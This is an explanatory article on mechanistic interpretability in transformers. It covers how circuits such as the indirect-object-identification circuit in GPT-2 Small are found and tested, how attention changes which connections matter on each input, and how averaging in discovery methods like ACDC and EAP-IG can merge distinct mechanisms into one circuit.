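# Input-dependent circuits and the search for stable mechanistic descriptions

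## What a circuit is and how a circuit explanation is tested

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Most of the work concerns language models, which are networks that predict what comes next in a text. A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces much of the network's behaviour on some set of inputs, such as addition problems or sentences that need the right name at the end. Researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though the network used the same parts and connections for every instance. There is some reason to doubt this, because almost all current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention determines separately for each input which positions in the text exchange information. A circuit found on one set of prompts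 may hold for every other prompt of the task, or only for some of them.

### From tokens to a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" has fourteen tokens if each word and the comma count as one. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

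The residual stream is a running sum. In each layer, the model's components read its current value, compute something from it and add the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer passes information to later layers through it.

The model has two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the stream at the current position. The QK half of the head determines where it attends, and the OV half determines what it copies from there. An MLP block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns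 the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Since all these contributions add up, a head in the second layer can affect a head in the eleventh without going through any component in between. One can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components. An edge runs from one component to a later one wherever the output of the first can reach the input of the second. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, for 156 components in all. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, put the number of edges on the order of ten thousand for GPT-2 Small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta.

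A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any sparse subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. The paper adds that the circuit found depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery.

### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence introduces two people and then has one of them give something to the other, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose the task because it is natural English but can be solved by a simple algorithm that discards the repeated name and outputs the other.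 They wrote 15 sentence templates and randomly filled in the names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which for this sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

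The circuit they found in GPT-2 Small consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which are central. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to both Johns. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. The other classes include two heads that make the right answer less likely, which the researchers had not expected, and eight "backup" heads that do little until someone disables the name movers.

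### Patching and ablation

A head may be active whenever the model gets the answer right and still contribute nothing to the answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers intervene on the head using a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour they want to explain. The corrupted prompt differs by a word or two, chosen so that the answer changes or disappears. For example, if the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

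Patching, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, then takes three runs of the model. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt, then on the corrupted one, and save the components' outputs. In the third run, they use the clean prompt again but replace one component's output with its saved value from the corrupted run, and the model recomputes everything after it. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

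Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads together with outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. They used other corrupted prompts to separate the information the heads convey about the repeated name's position from the information about its identity. Reversing the position alone lowered the difference to −0.99, while reversing the identity alone lowered it only to 1.77, which shows that the heads mostly convey position.

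Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two logic gates to show why these tests can disagree. If a late component needs the right input from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If the late component needs the right input from only one of them, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies that input, while denoising either one restores the behaviour.

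Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both versions of the sentence about the store contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects that some name is repeated would produce the same output on both, and patching would miss it. A corrupted prompt with a third person ("Bob gave an apple to") would expose that head. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the prompts used in the experiment.

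Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its mean over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This mean keeps the information that a name belongs at this point, but not which name. A third method inserts the component's output from another prompt, which makes ablation a use of patching.

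These options lead to different circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a toy transformer whose algorithm was known in advance because it had been compiled from a program. The model reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are x's. From one of its edges, the model uses only position numbers, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the model needs. The edge counts as part of the circuit only under the second test. Both results are correct, because the tests require the circuit to account for different amounts of the model's work. For IOI, the same choice determines whether the circuit has to explain why a name comes next at all, or only why that name is "Mary".

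### Faithfulness

To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. The benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference, m(full) its value for the intact model, m(C) its value when only the circuit C is left running, and m(empty) its value with every component ablated. Say the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then f(C) = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of what the components contribute. A score of 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit, a score of 1 that it matches the full model. Scores can leave this range: a circuit that omits heads working against the right answer may well exceed 1. Wang and colleagues used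 a simpler ratio without the empty circuit, and theirs came to 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%.

That 87% depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of whole heads, as the original study had done, the scores rose substantially, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Ablating with values from other prompts instead of means lowered the scores. Sentences that begin "When John and Mary" also scored systematically higher than those that begin "When Mary and John".

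The variation between prompts is more troubling for anyone who wants to apply the circuit to a particular sentence. With the method held fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Some of this variation arises because the denominator of the score is close to zero when the full model barely prefers either name. But an average can also hide real failures. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit gives 7 on the first and 1 on the second, then with an empty-circuit value of zero the average faithfulness is a perfect 1.0, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

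### Overlap between circuits

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. Researchers commonly compare two circuits with each other using the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements the circuits share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. It ranges from 0 for circuits that share nothing to 1 for identical circuits. For example, if one circuit consists of heads 8.6, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) and another of heads 7.9, 8.6, 9.9 and 10.0, they share three of five distinct heads, so the index is 3/5 = 0.6.

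The index depends on the sizes of the circuits. A circuit of 10 edges that lies inside a circuit of 40 scores only 0.25. Large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random picks of a tenth of all edges have an index of about 0.05, while two random picks of half of them have an index of about 0.33. The index also compares only which edges the circuits contain, so it can be low for two circuits that compute the same thing and high for two that differ in one crucial edge.

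### Four claims about a circuit

The claim "this is the circuit for IOI" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) distinguish four properties.

| Claim | What one does to test it |
|---|---|
| The circuit suffices for the behaviour | Ablate everything else and measure what remains |
| It is necessary | Ablate the circuit, and compare the damage with that from a random set of equal size and make-up |
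| It recurs across inputs of the task | Find a circuit for each prompt separately and see which components keep coming back |
| It is specific to the task | Ablate it, and compare the damage with that from ablating other tasks' circuits |

None of these guarantees the next. A part can do the job without being necessary. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. For the same reason, a circuit can pass a sufficiency test and still leave out much of what the model can use for the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and comparing how much each degraded. The two degraded similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal created a gap of as much as 3.09 between their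 logit differences, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Components that recur across prompts aren't necessarily important either. On Boolean logic problems, Li and Subramani found largely the same heads and MLP blocks from one prompt to the next, yet ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set. The results were weakest for specificity. Across six tasks and five models, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits, or 5.4 points more with a different method of scoring components. A transformer needs some components for nearly every task, so those components will pass a test of necessity on almost any task.

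*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses causal inference to explain what ablating a circuit can show. If the behaviour changes, that is sound evidence that this ablation affects it on the prompts evaluated. It does not show that the behaviour resides in this circuit alone, or that the effect will carry over to new prompts. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. An intervention that switches refusal off in the tested conditions does not show that the model has only one refusal mechanism, and it may fail on an untested jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusal).

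Researchers nonetheless usually generalize from some prompts to a whole task. They define the task, collect examples, average over them and report one circuit. Rai and colleagues object that no step tests whether the model handles all the examples in the same way, and that the procedure can return only one circuit even if the model does not.

The IOI study found early signs that a model can behave differently on variants of the same task. All the original templates repeat the subject's name and mention the indirect object once before the blank. Wang and colleagues also tried passages in which both names occur twice. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a middle sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the last sentence breaks off just before it names the person to whom John gave some milk. The answer is still "Mary", but GPT-2 Small preferred "John" 23% of the time, against 0.7%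 on the original prompts. The added length did not explain the errors, because the rate was 0.4% when the middle sentence mentioned John instead. On the harder passages, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern was absent from the sentences used to find the circuit, and the researchers did not explain how it worked.

A circuit found on some inputs may not hold for others. For example, a circuit that holds for new names in the original template may not hold for a new template or for a sentence that mentions a third person.

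## How attention changes the connections that matter on each input

A trained transformer uses the same weights for every prompt, but information takes different paths through it on different prompts. Most of this variation comes from the attention heads, which recompute the strength of their connections for each text. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra of these heads in small transformers that contain only attention heads, and the same algebra describes the heads of full-sized models.

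### Where a head attends and what it copies

Take one head and two tokens: a destination token, at whose position the head writes, and a source token, from which it may copy. Call their residual stream vectors x_d and x_s. The head first computes a score for the pair:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s

W_QK is a matrix of trained weights (models usually also divide the attention score by a constant). The score is bilinear, meaning it is proportional to the destination vector when the source vector is fixed, and vice versa. In the simplest case, the matrix multiplies one property of the destination by one property of the source. If the destination vector contains 2 units of "a name should come next" and the source vector contains 1 unit of "this is a name", the score is 2 × 1 = 2. A source with none of that property scores 0.

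The head does this for every source open to the destination and converts the row of scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

A(d, s) = exp(score(d, s)) / Σₖ exp(score(d, k))

The sum runs over all the sources k, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each source vector by a second trained matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

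output(d) = Σₛ A(d, s) W_OV x_s

The destination token affects an attention head's output only through the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes a characteristic error in one-layer models. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

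Trained models may still use the two matrices in a coordinated way. In preliminary work described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer that jointly learned what information moves and where it goes. Its features were easier to interpret than those of a version that learned what moves without regard to where it goes. The researchers took this as a sign that the two are coupled.

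### One coupling, two prompts

Suppose that an earlier component has written a direction u at the source, and that a later component reads a direction r at the destination. The head connects them with strength

A(d, s) × (rᵀ W_OV u)

For given directions u and r, the part in brackets (the coupling) depends only on the model's weights, but the attention weight in front of it changes with the prompt. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down connections through heads in this way and also multiply by how strongly the features at the two ends are active.

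Suppose a name mover head has a coupling of 1.5 between a name at the source and that name's logit, and the only source tokens are "Mary" and "John", in that order. On a prompt where John is the giver, the attention scores are (2, 0). Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the attention weights are 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. The head adds 1.5 × 0.88 = 1.32 to the logit of "Mary" and 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18 to that of "John". On a prompt where Mary is the giver, the scores are (0, 2), and the head adds 0.18 for "Mary" and 1.32 for "John". The strong connection now starts from a different token, even though the model's weights are the same.

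The differences multiply along a path through several heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a path as either carrying the stream forward unchanged or multiplying it by an attention weight and an OV matrix. Two heads that each attend with weight 0.88 pass on a factor of about 0.78, while two that attend with weight 0.12 pass on about 0.014, so a sevenfold difference at one head becomes a roughly 55-fold difference across two. The direct connection between an MLP block and a later one at the same position bypasses attention, so its weight is fixed apart from the effect of normalization described below.

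One experiment shows that attention can determine which computation a set of fixed weights carries out. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on the task of following links in a graph. The researchers froze the layers and trained only a linear map that adjusts the state entering the loop. Depending on that state, the same layers produced the node one link away or the node two links away. Copying the attention patterns from one kind of run into the other also switched which node the layers produced.

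### How earlier heads redirect later ones

In the first layer, attention scores depend only on the tokens and their positions. In later layers, each residual vector is a sum of the outputs of many earlier components, so each score is a sum with one term for every pairing of an output at the destination with an output at the source. If five components have written to each position, there are 25 terms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from this expansion in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* to trace which components made a head attend to a token.

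An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call V-, K- and Q-composition. In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier head wrote, and the two act like a single head that moves information in two steps. In K-composition, the earlier head writes at the source position and changes how well that position matches the later head's query. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the destination position and changes that query. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit use Q-composition, because they write at the end of the sentence, the position from which the name movers attend.

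An induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, relies on K-composition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes its QK half as matching the current token with a source preceded by the same token. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Berg" and later "Anna" again. An earlier head has written at "Berg" that the previous token was "Anna". From the second "Anna", the induction head attends to "Berg" and copies it to the output. If the earlier name had been "Anna Holm", the same two heads would have connected "Holm" to the output. A change of wording that redirects the earlier head would also redirect the induction head.

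### Why sources compete

Adding 5 to every score in a row does not change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Franco and colleagues therefore count a contribution as important only if it raises a source's score relative to the other scores in the row.

If an attention head gives three sources scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking attention to the first source raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The second source's weight triples, although its score has not changed.

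The effect of an ablation therefore depends on what one removes. Deleting only the information that the head would copy from the first source leaves the attention weights unchanged and removes only that contribution from the head's output. Setting the source's whole residual vector to zero lowers the source's attention score from 2 to 0, but it still receives 21% of the attention, while the second source receives 58%. A change in the output may then come from the missing information, the extra weight on other tokens, or both.

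### Freezing attention, and the gates that remain

To separate the two halves of an attention head, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and then running it again with those weights fixed. In a transformer without MLP blocks or normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the model only multiplies by fixed numbers and matrices and adds the results.

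Besides attention, full transformers have two other sources of nonlinearity, normalization and the MLPs. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model normalizes it by dividing the vector by a measure of its size, so the same contribution counts for less when other components have written a lot. Attribution graphs hold both attention and this divisor fixed because every path from one MLP nonlinearity to the next then becomes linear.

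The MLP blocks themselves can switch connections on and off. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives a small example built from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The gate receives a value v between −1 and 1 and a control bit b, and computes

g(b, v) = ReLU(v − M(1 − b)) − ReLU(−v − M(1 − b))

where M is a constant greater than 1. Let v be 0.6 and M be 2. With b = 1, the gate gives ReLU(0.6) − ReLU(−0.6) = 0.6, so the value passes through. With b = 0, it gives ReLU(−1.4) − ReLU(−2.6) = 0, and the value is blocked. Many current models have a softer gate in each MLP block, which multiplies one function of the input by another.

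*The neuroscience of transformers* contrasts attention with older networks, in which a feature's influence on later layers is largely fixed after training. Older networks also have gates that depend on the input, so the difference is partly one of degree. With attention, the input also determines which positions exchange information.

Freezing all three nonlinearities turns the whole model into a linear map. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the linear map reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But the map was accurate only for that exact input, not even for nearby ones, and Golden had to compute a new map for every sequence. An almost perfect linear map for one prompt is therefore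 no evidence that the same map works for another. Different maps also don't prove that the model used different methods, because a single method applied to different tokens produces different maps.

### Three senses of "connection"

Researchers use "connection" in at least three senses. The first is a connection that the weights allow. The edges of the usual component graph, which Li and Subramani also use, are connections in this sense, and they are the same for every prompt. Some connections of this kind may never have any effect. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that are never active together on real text.

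The second is a connection that is active on the current input, meaning that it carries a signal of appreciable size. A high attention weight doesn't guarantee this. A head may put 0.88 of its attention on a token, but if its coupling with the component that reads its output is zero, the connection contributes nothing. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) therefore treats raw attention as too weak an explanation. It extracts a small graph from the attention in a single run of the model, then tests by ablation whether that graph matters more than random sets of edges of the same size.

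The third is a connection whose removal changes the output on this input. An active connection can fail this test if others carry the same information. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "Aunt" with "Sally" when the text has already mentioned Aunt Sally. To prevent this completion, they had to intervene on the attention scores of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to.

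Ablating heads can also reveal effects that a tally of what each head copies misses. For example, an analysis that froze the name movers' attention would omit the S-inhibition heads' influence on that attention, even though ablating the S-inhibition heads in the normal model changes the answer.

A sufficient circuit falls between the second and third senses. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) searched a transformer for a small set of attention routes that preserves most of its performance. Circuits with 28% of the possible source-to-target relations still gave the exact answer on 93.4% of unseen problems, and 17 of the 18 relations kept were the same across three random seeds. The model could therefore do without the other 72% all at once, but the test doesn't show that it needs each remaining relation or uses all of them on every problem.

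### A transformer that composes functions by routing tokens

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced these changing connections in a model small enough to analyse from end to end. An encoder reads the prompt, and a decoder writes the answer and can attend to the encoder's tokens. Each has two layers of eight heads. A typical prompt opens with a question, such as "A S B". It then assigns colours to symbols (red to A, blue to B and pink to D) and defines the function S with an example, "B S D" becomes "pink blue pink". S therefore outputs the colour of its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the right answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The definitions change from prompt to prompt. The model answered 94% of test prompts correctly, and every test prompt used a combination of definitions absent from training.

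The heads solve the task by matching positions. In the definition, "pink" belongs to D, the third symbol of "B S D", and encoder heads attach the label "third" to it. Other encoder heads attach "third" to "blue" in the question, because B is the third symbol there. To produce the first word of the answer, one decoder head attends to "pink" and picks up the label "third". An output head then attends to "blue", the colour in the question with the same label, and copies it. For the second word, the first of these decoder heads attends to "blue" in the definition and picks up "first", so the output head copies "red".

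The output head's OV half raises the logit of whichever colour the head attends to throughout. If the question were "B S A", the same heads would carry "red" to the output first. A circuit that lists only heads would therefore be identical for both questions, but one that also specifies tokens would differ. Tang and colleagues also looked for a stored representation of each function, but linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's activations) identified the function no better than chance.

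To test the account, the researchers swapped the position labels of the question's two arguments on the source side and left the destination side fixed. The output head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one, as predicted. Randomly shuffling the labels had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, partly because two other heads do a similar job. Removing any single head made little difference, so the output head's connection to the correct colour is active on a given prompt but not strictly necessary.

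Tang and colleagues analysed only the attention heads, not the MLP blocks, which they expected to matter less for this kind of task. They found much the same circuit in a second model, which had three layers in each half and four heads per layer and handled functions of up to five arguments. One head in that model combined two of the original roles. When prompts follow the training format, a fixed set of heads can therefore handle new symbols and new functions by changing which tokens they connect. But the matching depends on the function symbol always being second. Performance fell to chance when the researchers moved it to the front, changing "A S B" to "S A B".

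## How discovery methods turn many prompts into one circuit

Most discovery methods search a graph in which each component is a single node, whichever tokens it reads from or writes to. An edge therefore stays the same when an attention head attends to a different token in a new prompt. This lets researchers score the edge on hundreds of prompts and combine the results, but the resulting circuit doesn't record which tokens the heads connected.

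In the usual procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers collect prompts for a task and pair each one with a corrupted version. They score every edge on every prompt and average each edge's scores across the prompts. Then they rank the edges and keep the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reach a target, often 80% faithfulness, on prompts they did not use for scoring. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the scores.

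### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had until then planned by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries the incoming edges one by one, replacing an edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge for good if

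D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

Here τ is a threshold the researcher chooses, and D is the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the current subgraph, averaged over all the prompts. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical.

ACDC averages over prompts before each decision. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01, and removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the others. The average rises by 0.005, so ACDC removes the edge, even though one prompt depends on it.

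Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Because each removal is permanent, the order in which ACDC tries the edges can change the result, as it did in one experiment. The larger obstacle is compute, since ACDC has to run the model again for every edge.

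### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, assume that the output keeps changing at the rate it has on the clean prompt, however far one moves an edge's value. Let z be the output of component u on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. Let L be the loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed. The score of the edge from u to a later component v is

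score(u → v) = (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the input of v. For example, if the edge carries a single number that is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.5, the score is (1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1. EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts.

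The estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by about a factor of two. EAP's rankings still matched circuits that people had found by hand better overall than ACDC did. Inaccurate scores can produce a useful ranking if they place the right edges near the top.

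EAP can miss an edge whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an edge's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat, and the edge's value is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If x and x′ are the token vectors that enter the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and K is the number of steps between them, then

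score(u → v) = (z′ − z)ᵀ × (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′))

with k running from 1 to K. In the example, let K be 5 and let the edge's value rise evenly along the way, through 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient of the loss is −1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, for an average of −0.2. The score is (0 − 3) × (−0.2) = 0.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 1, and more steps would bring it closer still.

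Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, running EAP-IG with five steps. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was large on subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" takes "are"), where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, scored by logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues offer thirteen discovery methods in one software library and recommend EAP-IG as the default in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

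### What averaging keeps and what it loses

A common way to combine prompts is to average each edge's signed scores across them, then rank the edges by the absolute value of the average (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). Ranking by absolute value keeps edges that consistently work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues wanted these edges in the circuit because they are part of what the model does. The invented scores below show the result of this method when prompts 1 and 2 rely on different edges from prompts 3 and 4.

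| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A three-edge circuit would consist of A, B and D, although no prompt uses both A and B. It would exclude edge C, which affects every prompt, because C's effects of +1 and −1 cancel. It would also exclude edge E, although E is the second most important edge on prompt 4. If we ranked the edges separately for each prompt, A, B and D would not be the top three for any of them.

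Syed and colleagues define their score as an absolute value, and averaging absolute scores would prevent the cancellation. A, B and C would then each average 1 and together form the circuit. But the average still wouldn't show that C helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half.

The average also gives some prompts more weight than others. Wu and colleagues point out that, because gradients add up, averaging the scores amounts to scoring the sum of all the logit differences. A pair of prompts that changes the logit difference by 6 therefore tends to influence the ranking more than one that changes it by 1.

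Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that automatic methods commonly sum an edge's scores over all token positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can therefore rank as the least important of all. This is a particular risk with attention heads that do different things at different tokens.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI had both positive and negative scores across ten samples, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. It treats these changes in sign as possible evidence of noise and filters out the unstable edges. That is reasonable if noise is the cause, but the filter could also remove an edge like C, whose score would change sign from one sample to another.

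### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether averaging can merge two mechanisms into one circuit in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used two tasks that have little in common. The first was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The second was entity binding, in which the prompt places one object in each of two lettered boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. With EAP-IG, they found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 600 prompts split evenly between the two tasks. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

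| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task. The addition circuit did worse on entity binding than an empty circuit. But the circuit found from the mixed prompts was as faithful on addition as the addition circuit, and more faithful on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit.

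The mixed circuit seems to be largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. If the model had a third mechanism that handled both tasks, one would expect many more edges to be in neither.

The result held for other pairs of tasks. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit found with EAP-IG scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task in their pair, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mix didn't have to be even. When IOI made up 30%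 of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% the two were equally faithful.

Merging also occurs without gradient estimates. When Rai and colleagues ablated each edge directly on the same pair of tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion, while the single-task circuits scored −0.15 and 0.14 on each other's tasks.

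Merging doesn't always happen, however. With plain EAP in Llama, the circuit from the mix of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it covered essentially one task. The original pattern appeared in seven of the nine pairs tested with EAP. The scoring method therefore partly determines which mechanisms end up in a circuit.

### Why high faithfulness doesn't show a single mechanism

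A faithfulness test doesn't check whether each prompt needs every edge in the circuit. When the mixed circuit runs on an addition problem, the edges for entity binding stay in place, and they don't lower the score as long as they don't disturb the answer. The only limit on such extra edges is the circuit's allowed size, which is generous here, since 5% of about a million edges is 50,000.

A circuit can look general just because it is large. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for naming categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". It scored 0.61 on a different task, naming the country a capital belongs to, while the circuit for that task scored only 0.2 on naming categories. They attribute the difference to the category circuit being much larger.

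Detecting a mixture requires treating prompts or edges separately. For example, one could ablate only the edges found on entity binding and check whether the model can still add. If it can, the circuit contains at least one part that addition doesn't need. Testing the circuit on more prompts from the same mix would not reveal this, because the circuit would pass on those too.

The researchers in this experiment knew they were mixing two tasks, but when prompts for a single task rely on different mechanisms, researchers may not know it. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different variants of one task often fail on each other's prompts. If a circuit is derived from prompts covering all the variants, it may be highly faithful only because it is large enough to include the edges each variant needs.

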